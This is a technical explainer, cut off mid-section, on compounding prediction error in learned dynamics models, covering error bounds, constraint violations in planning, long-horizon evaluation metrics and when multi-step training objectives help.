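# Multi-step training objectives for reducing compounding prediction error

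## How small prediction errors grow into constraint violations

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Engineers fit these models to recorded data when they have no reliable simulator of the system, such as a robot arm, a chemical reactor or a car on a track. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a dynamics model and uses it to choose actions that earn reward. Most dynamics models are trained to predict a single step. To predict ten, fifty or several hundred steps ahead, users feed each prediction back into the model as the next input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout, and its length in steps is the horizon.

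Every prediction in a rollout after the first starts from a slightly wrong state, so the error tends to grow. This growth is called compounding error. Multi-step training objectives are meant to reduce it by changing what the model learns from, or what it outputs, so that accuracy many steps ahead counts during training.

### Planning under a constraint

To plan with a model, a program proposes many action sequences, uses the model to predict the trajectory each would produce, scores the trajectories and keeps the best sequence. In model-predictive control, the program executes only the first action of that sequence, observes the new state and plans again. A model can also supply imagined experience for training a policy (a rule that maps states to actions). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can keep the model's biases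 even if it never queries the model again.

Many systems have limits as well as goals. The usual formal statement attaches a cost $c_t$ to each step alongside the reward $r_t$ and asks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost budget. A stricter version drops the average and requires every state $s_t$ to stay inside a safe set, for instance pressure below a fixed maximum at all times. The choice matters a good deal. A policy with an average cost of 1 may incur a cost of 1 in every run, or nothing in 99 runs and 100 in the last. As Wang and colleagues stress, a planner can satisfy an expected-cost budget while permitting a few severe violations. A constraint violation, in what follows, is an executed state that breaks its limit or an executed trajectory that exceeds its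 budget.

The planner cannot check either condition on the real system before acting, so it checks the rollout instead. The safety of the plan therefore depends on how closely the rollout matches what the real system will do.

### The gap that one-step training leaves

One-step training splits each recorded trajectory into examples that pair a state and action with the next state, and minimises the average prediction error. Every input state comes from the recording, an arrangement known as teacher forcing. Its appeal is partly computational. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues note in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that, for a linear model, the one-step squared loss has a closed-form solution, whereas the corresponding multi-step loss is non-convex.

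In a rollout, only the first input is a true state, and the rest are the model's own outputs. The training data contain no examples that start from these outputs, and sometimes could not contain any. Venkatraman and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose predicted coordinates lie off the circle it swings on. No real trajectory passes through that point, so recording more data could not supply an example. A low one-step error on held-out data therefore does not establish how the model will behave on most of its inputs in a rollout.

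### A bound on the growth of error

How fast the error can grow depends on the model's accuracy and its Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two inputs. If two states are 0.01 apart and $L = 1.1$, the model's predictions from them under the same action are at most 0.011 apart.

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the model, and start both from the same state under the same actions. Write $x_k$ for the true state after $k$ steps, $\hat x_k$ for the predicted one, and $e_k$ for the distance between them. The error at the next step splits into two parts:

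$$\hat x_{k+1} - x_{k+1} = \big[\hat f(\hat x_k, a_k) - \hat f(x_k, a_k)\big] + \big[\hat f(x_k, a_k) - f(x_k, a_k)\big].$$

The left bracket is old error passing through the model, and its size is at most $L e_k$. The right bracket is the fresh one-step error that the model makes from a true state. If that never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$ and taking the worst case at every step gives $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon(1 + L)$, then $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$, and in general

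$$e_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $k\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. With a one-step error of 0.01 the worst case comes out as follows.

| Lipschitz constant | Bound at step 10 | Bound at step 50 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | never exceeds 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | grows in proportion to the horizon |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | grows exponentially |

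All three models would perform equally well on a one-step test. At $L = 1.1$, the bound doubles roughly every seven steps once the horizon is long, so halving the one-step error extends usable prediction by about seven steps.

Venkatraman and colleagues prove a version of this bound for deterministic systems. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to random systems and show that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the true system's. Using the true system's constant changes the middle term of the split, and the one-step error then has to stay below $\varepsilon$ at the predicted states, where teacher forcing supplies no data. Asadi and colleagues assume that the error limit holds at every state and action, which no finite test set can confirm. Even the version above needs $\varepsilon$ to hold on the states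 that the planned actions lead to, and a planner can choose actions that are not in the recorded data.

The formula gives an upper limit. Actual error can be smaller because errors partly cancel or because the dynamics pull trajectories together in some regions. Asadi and colleagues show that the limit is tight when the model is deterministic and linear. Venkatraman and colleagues report something close to this worst case on data from a slot car, whose position on the track runs from 0 to 1. They used a standard identification method to fit a linear model whose largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, so error in one direction grew by about 1.2% per step. The root-mean-square error was 0.0125 over 50-step predictions, but over 300-step predictions it was 0.54, more than half the track's length, which makes those predictions useless.

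### Jiang's objection

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) argues that the theory does not justify the poor reputation model-based reinforcement learning has gained from exponential error growth. He writes that its error propagation is comparable to, and sometimes better than, that of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy or a value function without predicting states.

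His evidence is the simulation lemma, a standard result about the return (the total discounted reward) that a policy earns. Let $\gamma < 1$ be the discount factor, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective horizon, and let $V_{\max}$ be the largest possible return. The gap between the return in the model and the return in reality is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|P(\cdot|s,a) - P^\star(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\big],$$

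where $P$ and $P^\star$ are the model's and the real distribution over next states, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy really visits. The error accumulates in proportion to the effective horizon, with no exponential anywhere. Jiang adds that linear accumulation is the best one can hope for in general, and that when it comes to planning, popular model-free methods often incur a quadratic dependence on the horizon while model-based methods keep the linear one.

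Both results are correct, but they use different measures of one-step error. The simulation lemma uses total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions place on different outcomes and ignores how far apart those outcomes are. Suppose the total variation error is 1% per step. Then we can pair the model with reality so that their next states are identical 99% of the time, and the chance that they diverge within $k$ steps is at most $k$%. Their states are identical until they diverge, so there is no small error for the dynamics to amplify.

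A typical neural dynamics model does not satisfy that assumption. It outputs one predicted state and is trained to minimise squared distance. If the prediction is off by 0.01, the predicted and real outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation error is 1, its maximum, just as it would be if the prediction were off by 100. Asadi and colleagues use the same observation to argue for a distance-based measure. The simulation lemma still holds when the error is at its maximum, but its bound is larger than any gap that could occur. Jiang concludes that the problem probably lies in the one-step error, which is the wrong kind for the theory, rather than in the accumulation.

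He also notes that if the value function (the expected return from each state) changes only slightly between nearby states, a small squared-distance error does imply a small error in return. Whether the value function is that smooth depends partly on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives $\gamma L < 1$ as the condition for the distance-based bound on value error to stay finite. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a model with $L = 0.9$ meets this condition, but one with $L = 1.1$ does not.

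In constrained problems, the lemma carries over from rewards to costs, so it covers a budget on expected cost. But a hard limit assigns cost 0 to a state just inside it and cost 1 to a state just outside, so no smoothness assumption holds at the boundary. The error that matters near a limit is the distance between the predicted and real states, which can grow exponentially.

### From a wrong prediction to a broken limit

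A cart must stay below position 1.00, and its planner uses a model with one-step error 0.01 and Lipschitz constant $L = 1.1$ to plan ten steps ahead. The model predicts that one plan will end at 0.93, the furthest point the cart reaches. The planner picks this plan because it is predicted to satisfy the constraint and earns more reward than a cautious plan that ends at 0.80. By step 10 the prediction may be wrong by 0.16, so the real cart may reach 1.09. If it does, the plan is a missed violation, meaning that it breaks a constraint the model predicted it would satisfy. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 and the same one-step error, the same plan could have ended no further than 0.995.

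Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, deliberately induced constraint violations through prediction error in a simulated navigation task with a forbidden disk and an outer boundary. They gave the planner exact distances to both but introduced an 80% speed error into its dynamics. It planned a safe arc, but the executed path violated the constraints in 3 of 5 random seeds. By contrast, when they kept the dynamics correct and added noise to the distances, the planner became over-cautious and stopped short of the goal, but violated no constraints. With only five seeds and such a crude error, the experiment shows how dynamics errors can cause violations, but not how often they do.

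Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) give an industrial example in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They trained a recurrent network on data from a simulated two-phase reactor run by conventional controllers, then used the network to optimise the valve settings for raising production from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The optimised settings changed abruptly, unlike those of a conventional controller. When applied to the reactor, they drove it far from the trajectory the network had predicted and past its pressure limit of 300 kPa.

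That plan ran open-loop, without correction. Replanning at every step limits the damage because each new observation resets the error to zero, but it cannot help if the error becomes apparent only when the system is too close to stop in time. In another experiment by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, a body with momentum approached the forbidden disk from 1.60 units away. It avoided the disk at speed 1.4, where it needed 0.82 units to stop, but clipped it at speed 2.0, where it needed 1.67.

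Search finds such errors systematically. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 unsafe plans and the model wrongly clears 1% of them, so that about ten pass the check. Unsafe plans often score well, since a limit that never ruled out a high-scoring plan would hardly need stating. If any of the ten outscores the safe candidates, the planner executes it. A 1% error rate over all unsafe plans can therefore become a very high error rate over executed plans, and a wider search raises it further. Boney and colleagues describe planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In their tests on a simulated running robot, a gradient-based optimiser exploited the model's errors so badly that it failed outright, while a sampling-based one still worked. On the much simpler Cartpole task, where the model was accurate and there were few actions to search over, neither optimiser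 found anything to exploit.

It is less clear whether stronger optimisers are generally more dangerous. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with received returns for several planners and found that all of them overestimated returns by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 at a horizon of 10. It found no evidence that its planner, which combines gradients with sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did. These results are only indirect evidence about missed violations, because they concern return and part of the overestimate came from a value estimate deliberately trained to be high.

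### Four remedies

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) reviews several ways to contain compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it. Four of these change the training objective or the form of the prediction.

- A rollout loss compares several steps of the model's own rollout with the recorded trajectory, so that training penalises the drift itself.
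- Hallucinated replay keeps the one-step form but trains on pairs whose input is a state the model predicted and whose target is the true next state.
- A direct multi-step model, such as the one in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), maps the current state and a sequence of actions straight to a state several steps ahead, without chaining.
- A diffusion planner, like other sequence models of whole trajectories, generates all the steps together, in its case by removing noise from the trajectory in repeated passes.

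## Measuring prediction error over long horizons

Before choosing among these remedies, an engineer needs to know how far ahead the current model predicts well. The engineer has to measure this by running the model over many steps on held-out data, because a one-step test cannot show it.

### The test procedure

The test set should consist of whole held-out episodes, where an episode is one continuous recording. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so a random split of steps would put near-copies of the test states into the training set. The episode boundaries also have to be correct. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot and found that the released data joined ten episodes without marking the boundaries, so 352 of the 9,961 training windows contained the end of one episode followed by the start of the next.

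Each rollout should start from a true state, and a recurrent model needs a sequence of them to initialize its hidden state. Singh gives the model 32 true states and scores only the steps after them.

Replaying the recorded actions tests the model alone. If a policy recomputes each action from the predicted state, wrong states produce wrong actions, which produce worse states. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that recomputing the actions raised error about tenfold on their simulated robots. Each state must also be paired with the action taken in it. The evaluation code that Singh examined used the action from one step too early, which raised one-step error by 55%.

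It helps to plot error against horizon, using a median curve with an upper percentile rather than a mean, because a few bad rollouts may be the ones that exceed a limit. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) also reduces the curve to one number, the time at which error first exceeds half the natural spread of the states. If error never exceeds that threshold during the test, the length of the test is a lower bound on this time.

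### Three error measures

Let $x^{(i)}_{h,j}$ be dimension $j$ of the true state, $h$ steps into test trajectory $i$, and let $\hat x^{(i)}_{h,j}$ be its predicted value. There are $N$ trajectories and $D$ dimensions.

Normalised root-mean-square error (nRMSE) compares the typical error with the typical spread of the states:

$$\text{nRMSE}(h)=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i,j}\big(\hat x^{(i)}_{h,j}-x^{(i)}_{h,j}\big)^2},$$

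where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each dimension in the training data, averaged over dimensions. This version pools the dimensions before dividing, so dimensions with large numerical values dominate. Suppose position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and velocity one of 2 m/s. A model that predicts velocity perfectly but misses position by 0.1 m scores 0.07, which looks excellent, although its position error is as large as the position's whole typical spread. Dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation first gives 0.71.

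Relative L1 error divides the total absolute error by the total absolute size of the true state:

$$\text{relL1}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\sum_j|\hat x^{(i)}_{h,j}-x^{(i)}_{h,j}|}{\sum_j|x^{(i)}_{h,j}|}.$$

After normalisation, the average state is zero, so the denominator of the relative error shrinks whenever the system passes close to its average. In one dimension, an error of 0.1 is 5% when the true value is 2 and 1,000% when it is 0.01. A single step with a 1,000% error among 99 at 5% triples the average relative error. The problem is smaller with dozens of dimensions, because they are rarely all close to zero at once.

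The explained variance, R2, is computed for each dimension and then averaged:

$$R2_j(h)=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(\hat x^{(i)}_{h,j}-x^{(i)}_{h,j}\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(x^{(i)}_{h,j}-\bar x_{h,j}\big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar x_{h,j}$ is the mean of the true values. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the range of R2 as 0 to 1, but a rollout that predicts worse than the mean scores below zero. Because R2 uses squared error, a score of 0.99 means a typical error of a tenth of a standard deviation, which may be more than the distance to a limit. The same absolute error also gives a lower R2 on less varied test data, so *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sensibly plots separate R2 curves for data from a random policy and from a half-expert one.

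Averaging any of these measures over steps hides how the error changes with the horizon. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) reports the mean of R2 over horizons 1 to 50. A model with an R2 of 0.8 at every horizon gets the same mean as one with an R2 of 1 for the first 40 steps and 0 for the last 10. The second model is better for planning 20 steps ahead, but probably worse for planning 50 steps ahead.

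### Baselines

These scores are easier to interpret alongside those of three predictors that involve no learned dynamics. One always predicts the training mean, one holds the last true state, and one repeats a periodic pattern such as a robot's stride. Each predicts well in some cases. For a joint that swings in a sine wave once a second, sampled 50 times a second, holding the last state gives an R2 of 0.98 at one step but −3 at 25 steps, when the joint is on the opposite side of its swing. Repeating the previous cycle gives perfect predictions for this joint at every horizon.

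An R2 of 0.98 is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about this joint. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024) includes that check in its metric by replacing the learned dynamics with "no change" and requiring the real model to score clearly higher.

Predicting the mean is often the hardest baseline to beat at long horizons. On Singh's robot, it had an nRMSE of 0.94 over 368 steps, compared with 1.1 for each of the other two baselines and 3.8 for a model trained one step at a time. Without these baselines, one learned model can appear much better than another even when both predict poorly.

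### Counting independent evidence

Singh's ten episodes have about 1,000 steps each, which gives roughly 6,000 possible 400-step test trajectories, but at most 20 can be chosen without overlap. Trajectories that start one step apart share 399 of their 400 steps, so a model that fails on one will almost certainly fail on the other. Treating all 6,000 as independent could make a confidence interval about 17 times too narrow.

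Singh counts only the non-overlapping trajectories and computes intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole trajectories, which keeps the steps within each one together. Even then, a small test set limits the conclusions. Two held-out episodes provide four trajectories. If two models are equally good, the chance that either one beats the other on all four is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 1 in 8. Winning on every trajectory brings this chance below the usual 5% threshold only if there are at least six independent trajectories.

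Retraining the model with a different pair of episodes held out each time lets every episode serve as test data once. Singh did this and tested on all 20 trajectories, but the retrained models share most of their training data, so the result applies to this dataset rather than to robots in general. Training with more random seeds is also worthwhile because it measures how much training runs vary, but it adds no test trajectories.

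### Which systems compound error

In 2022, Lambert and colleagues set out to find which properties of a system make error grow. Their main test bed was a simulated linear system with three state variables,

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is random noise and all the eigenvalues of $A$ equal a chosen number $\rho$. With $\rho$ below 1 the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance eventually dies away. They trained one-step neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others, then added simulated and real robots.

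| What they varied | Effect on long-horizon error |
|---|---|
| Stability ($\rho$) | Levelled off when clearly stable, worsened quickly near 1, diverged too fast to plot above 1 |
| Process noise | Raised the level of error but not its rate of growth |
| State dimension, 3 to 81 | Little effect on growth once they bounded the size of $A$ |
| Amount of training data | Little gain beyond 10 trajectories on the linear system |
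| Model type | No consistent ranking across robots |
| Sampling rate, on a real quadrotor | Lower error at the lower rate |

Stability had the largest effect on long-horizon prediction error, consistent with the bound from the Lipschitz constant. The sampling result occurs because the state barely changes between samples that are close together, so measurement noise makes up a larger share of each training target.

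The linear experiment has limited generality because Lambert and colleagues drew new random matrices $A$ and $B$ for every trajectory, so no single model could learn what an action would do. In a stable system the influence of the starting state fades, leaving mostly the unpredictable effects of the actions. That would explain why the error levelled off, and why always predicting zero did about as well as a neural network. When the researchers removed the actions' effect, error fell about a hundredfold.

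A model can be unusable even if its prediction error stops growing. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, error levelled off because the true trajectories stay within a bounded region. In most of the simulations, the predictions were already useless for control by the time this happened.

### Two diagnoses from 2026

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, argue that "compounding error" is too vague a description because it leaves out what kind of error compounds. In their account, rollouts continue a plausible motion but lose the forces behind it, such as friction and contact with the ground. They tested DreamerV3, a system that learns a dynamics model and trains a policy on its rollouts, on a simulated two-legged walker. Their measure compares each predicted state with what constant-velocity motion would give:

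$$\text{iKCE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat x_{t+1}-\text{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_t$ holds the walker's height and vertical speed, and $\text{kin}$ moves it forward one step at that speed. Forces on the walker raise the score, so a change in friction should alter it.

Across a 17-fold range of friction, the score in the physics simulator rose as the ground became more slippery, and the policy's reward fell from about 650 to 200. In the model's rollouts, the score stayed flat across three training runs and a fourth whose training data covered the full range of friction. The simulator's scores also spiked sharply at footfalls, while the model's were smooth after the first step or two.

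The finding that the model doesn't respond to friction is well supported for this one task and model, but the explanation that it just extrapolates motion is less certain. Each rollout started from five observations covering 125 milliseconds, less than one stride, which may contain too little information about friction for any model to use. The model's rollouts also departed from constant-velocity motion 30 to 180 times more than the real ones did, which is odd if it only extrapolates. Schäfer and colleagues base their case on the lack of response to friction. The missing spikes at contact matter for testing whatever their cause. Contacts occupy few steps, so errors there barely change an average over the rollout, and checking a limit on impact force requires separate error figures for those steps.

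Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study systems whose state is a network, such as software agents connected to tools. When the connections are fixed, their bound has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, with the growth factor split into a part for the network's shape and a part for the model's weights. When the model also predicts the connections, errors in the nodes add to errors in the connections, and vice versa. If each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 times its size per step on its own, but also adds 0.2 times its size to the other, the combined error can grow by a factor of 1.1 per step.

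Their abstract states that rollout error increases with horizon, but their results with fixed connections mostly don't show this. For five of the six models, median error fell to a minimum between steps 8 and 16, then rose slightly, and at step 48 was still below its one-step value. Disturbances die out in that simulator, so early errors fade. The sixth model, a plain graph convolutional network, diverged in 10 of 21 runs. Fully connected networks had by far the largest estimated growth factor, about 225, but the lowest median error at step 32, so estimating a bound cannot replace measuring error over the horizon.

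### Error at a safety limit

A model can have a low average error and still be wrong about the one quantity that has a limit, so that quantity needs its own error curve. The sign of the error also matters, because underestimating pressure is dangerous, while overestimating it only leads to cautious plans. Since a limit is exceeded at the peak, a useful measure is the true peak minus the predicted peak for each rollout. For the cart in the earlier example, this difference could be as much as 0.16.

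The same figure should be computed separately for rollouts whose predicted peak is close to the limit, because the decision depends on those plans. These rollouts have to be selected by predicted peak, since the planner has no other information to use. There may be few of them if the data came from a cautious controller, so their number should be reported with the result. A model's own uncertainty estimate is no substitute for this measurement, because in Singh's tests it ranked errors well but understated their size.

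Finally, the missed-violation rate measures what share of the plans predicted to respect the limit break it when executed. For example, an engineer might run 200 plans in a simulator, including some that the model rejected.

| | Stayed within limit | Broke limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to stay within limit | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Predicted to break limit | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 179 | 21 | 200 |

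The missed-violation rate is 9/180, or 5%. The model missed 9 of the 21 actual violations, or 43%, which measures how well it detects danger. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, only two percentage points higher than the 89.5% it would score by declaring every plan safe.

The rate depends on where the plans came from. Recorded action sequences give an estimate without new trials, but that estimate leaves out the effect of the planner's search. The test should therefore use plans that the planner selected and execute each one to the end, because replanning after the first action would leave the rest of the prediction untested.

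Small counts also leave wide uncertainty in the miss rate. If the starting states are independent, 9 misses in 180 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 9%. Even after 100 executed plans with no misses, a true rate of 3% would still be possible.

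## Deciding whether multi-step training will help

Error that grows with the horizon is not enough to justify multi-step training. One-step training can be more accurate, even at long horizons, if the data record the full state and the model class can represent the dynamics. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues proved this for linear systems in *Learning with Imperfect Models* (2025), and also showed that direct multi-step models can do much better when part of the state is hidden. They extended the analysis to rollout losses and control in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026).

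### Three least-squares problems

The system has a state $x_t$, an action $a_t$ and an observation $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Ba_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t.$$

The process noise $w_t$ disturbs the state, so its effect carries over into later steps, while the sensor noise $v_t$ affects only one reading. Every model in the comparison is linear and receives only the latest observation and the planned actions.

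One-step training chooses matrices $G$ and $F$ to minimise the error of the next observation:

$$\min_{G,F}\sum_t\big\|y_{t+1}-Gy_t-Fa_t\big\|^2.$$

A rollout loss fits the same two matrices, but scores $H$ steps of the model's own rollout:

$$\min_{G,F}\sum_t\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\|y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h}\big\|^2,\qquad \hat y_{t+h}=G\hat y_{t+h-1}+Fa_{t+h-1},\qquad \hat y_t=y_t.$$

A direct multi-step model has a separate pair of matrices for each step ahead:

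$$\min_{M_h,N_h}\sum_t\big\|y_{t+h}-M_hy_t-N_h\,(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})\big\|^2\qquad\text{for } h=1,\dots,H.$$

With two observed variables, one action and a horizon of five, the one-step model has 6 parameters under either loss, and the direct model has 70.

### When the observation is the full state

If $y_t=x_t$, the latest observation contains everything about the past that matters for the future, and all three methods recover the true dynamics given unlimited data. Somalwar and colleagues show that the avoidable part of each method's prediction error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. The constant of proportionality is smallest for one-step training, larger for the rollout loss and largest for the direct model, so one-step training needs the least data to reach a given accuracy.

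Noise in the targets explains why the rollout loss does worse than one-step training. A one-step target contains one new disturbance, while a target five steps ahead contains five, and windows that start one step apart share most of their disturbances. Rollout training therefore estimates the same 6 parameters from noisier and more repetitive targets. When the noise is normally distributed, one-step least squares is also the maximum-likelihood method, which is as precise as any method can be in large samples.

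The direct model is trained on the same noisy targets and has many more parameters. It also estimates the one-step and two-step matrices separately, even though the true two-step matrix is the square of the one-step matrix. A one-step model has this relation built in under either loss.

For a single variable that keeps a fraction $a$ of its value at each step, with no actions and a horizon of two, the error formulas reduce to $(1+4a^2)/N$ for one-step training and $(2+3a^2)/N$ for the direct model, in units of the process noise variance. At $a=0.5$, these give $2.00/N$ and $2.75/N$, so the direct model needs about 38% more data for the same accuracy. At $a=0.9$, it needs less than 5% more, and the difference vanishes as $a$ approaches 1.

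The direct model can remain less efficient in larger systems. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system with two variables, one decaying at 0.75 per step and the other at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The direct model was less efficient in all three cases. Its disadvantage also grows with the horizon.

### When part of the state is hidden

Sensor noise or an unmeasured state variable makes the model class misspecified, meaning that no choice of $G$ and $F$ reproduces the dynamics. Some avoidable error, called the bias, then remains however much data the engineer collects. Bias is lowest for the direct model, higher for the rollout loss, and highest for one-step training, which is the reverse of the order above.

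To prove this, we leave out the actions and stack the maps from the current observation to each of the next $H$ observations into one matrix. With unlimited data, the direct model learns the best of all such matrices, and training with the rollout loss gives the best matrix whose blocks are successive powers $G, G^2,\dots,G^H$. One-step training also produces a matrix of powers, but chooses $G$ using only the first step. Since matrices of powers are a subset of all the stacked matrices, the direct model does at least as well as the rollout-trained model, which in turn does at least as well as the one-step model.

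This argument assumes that the rollout loss covers the same steps as the test and weights each step equally, so it gives no guarantee for a model trained on two-step rollouts and tested at twenty steps. The result also concerns only bias. With little data, noise in the direct model's 70 parameter estimates may add more error than its lower bias removes.

### A worked example

Suppose a vessel's excess temperature falls to 90% of its previous value at each time step, apart from random disturbances. Real temperature variation accounts for 80% of the variance in the readings, and sensor noise accounts for the rest. The current reading shows an excess of 10 degrees. An operator wants to open the vessel five steps from now, which is safe only if the excess is below 4 degrees by then.

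Noise usually accounts for part of an unusually high reading, so the expected true excess given a reading of 10 is only 8. After five steps of decay, the expected excess is $8\times0.9^5$, or about 4.7, so the vessel will probably still be too hot.

One-step training regresses each reading on the one before. As Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015) explain in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of variance that is not noise, here $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. This is the best possible slope for predicting one step ahead, but a five-step rollout applies it five times. The rollout therefore repeats the 20% reduction for sensor noise at every step, although only the first input was a noisy reading. Its overall slope is $0.72^5\approx0.19$, and it predicts 1.9. The best five-step slope applies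 the reduction only once, giving $0.8\times0.9^5\approx0.47$.

Training with a two-step rollout loss fits a single slope $g$ so that $g$ is close to 0.72 and $g^2$ is close to 0.648, the best two-step slope. Minimising $(g-0.72)^2+(g^2-0.648)^2$ gives a slope of about 0.78.

| Training | Slope | Predicted excess after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.72 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
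| Two-step rollout loss | 0.78 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Five-step rollout loss | 0.84 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Direct | one per step | 7.2 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

Of one-step training, the two-step loss and the direct model, only the direct model predicts that the vessel will be above the limit. A five-step rollout loss also predicts this, but barely, and its one-step prediction is 8.4 when the best is 7.2. The direct model estimates only one number per horizon in this example, so a few dozen readings should be enough for it to predict step five more accurately than the others.

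A slope of 0.86 would match the best prediction at step five exactly, but it would predict 8.6 after one step. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for linear models that take two past readings as input. For any such two-step model, some one-step model gives the same predictions when applied twice. They conclude that linear recursion has no built-in bias. This is compatible with the ordering above because they consider one horizon at a time. The bias appears when an engineer fits the parameters to one-step targets or needs the same parameters to work at every horizon.

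The engineer could also repair the model itself by giving sensor noise its own term, as Schuurman and colleagues recommend, so that the fit estimates the 0.9 decay and the noise separately. This one-step model corrects the reading from 10 to 8 once, then applies 0.9 five times to predict 4.7. Sensor noise and real fluctuations become hard to tell apart when the true slope is close to zero, because then neither carries over to the next reading. In Schuurman and colleagues' data on the daily mood of eight women, measurement error made up roughly 30–50% of the variance, so the 20% assumed here is not extreme.

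A cruder fix is to add the previous reading to the model's input. One-step training then gives a long-run decay rate of about 0.84 instead of 0.72. If the current reading is 10 and the previous one was 7.2, the average in that case, the five-step prediction rises from 1.9 to 3.8. This closes about two thirds of the gap without changing the loss, but the prediction is still on the wrong side of the limit.

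The error can also go in the other direction. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable drives an observed one. Both decay at 0.9, but the hidden variable's influence makes the observed one look much more persistent, and one-step training fits a slope of 0.99. From an observation of 10, that slope predicts 8.0 after twenty steps, but the best prediction is 3.7. If the upper limit is 4, a planner using this model would reject a plan that is probably safe. So you can't tell from the presence of a hidden variable alone whether the rollout will be too cautious or too optimistic.

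### Prediction error and control

Somalwar and colleagues then used each model for model-predictive control with a 20-step horizon. The controller minimised the sum of squared observations and squared actions, with no constraint on either.

Their partially observed system had two variables, and the sensor measured only one of them, with noise. When the measured variable decayed at 0.6 per step, controllers based on the one-step and rollout-trained models both stabilised the system, although the one-step model failed with small datasets. At a decay rate of 0.75, only the controller based on the direct model stabilised it. The system settles without any control, so the other two controllers performed worse than no control.

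Somalwar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the direct model may succeed where the others fail. First, more accurate predictions give a controller closer to the ideal one, and any controller close enough to the ideal will stabilise the system. Second, long-horizon errors come mainly from the slowest parts of the motion. After 20 steps, a component that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step still has 12% of its original size, while one multiplied by 0.5 has practically disappeared. The slow components also determine whether the system is stable, so training on distant steps improves accuracy on the components that matter for control. Both reasons are plausible, but Somalwar and colleagues did not work out in general when the direct model will succeed and the others fail.

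In a fully observed system, one-step training gave lower control cost than the rollout loss. This agrees with the accompanying theory, which gives the same ranking up to a term that shrinks exponentially with the planning horizon. The direct model also had lower control cost than the rollout-trained model, even though its predictions were worse. This is probably because control cost depends only on errors that change the controller's actions, whereas prediction error counts all errors. The theory does not yet cover the direct model in control.

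Lower prediction error also did not always improve control in models that predict the state after a whole block of actions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) compared block lengths in reinforcement learning from recorded data. Lengthening the blocks from 1 to 5 to 10 actions reduced rollout error and improved the policy. Blocks of 25 reduced error further but gave no better policy, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with block length, which makes it harder to learn to choose among them. *FlexiWorld* (2026) found that blocks of ten actions predicted the end state better than blocks of five at every distance tested on two tasks. These predictions used an expert's actions, and the paper cautions that control depends instead on the actions the planner generates and selects.

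### Nonlinear systems and the limits of the theory

Somalwar and colleagues tested one nonlinear system, with two variables $p$ and $q$:

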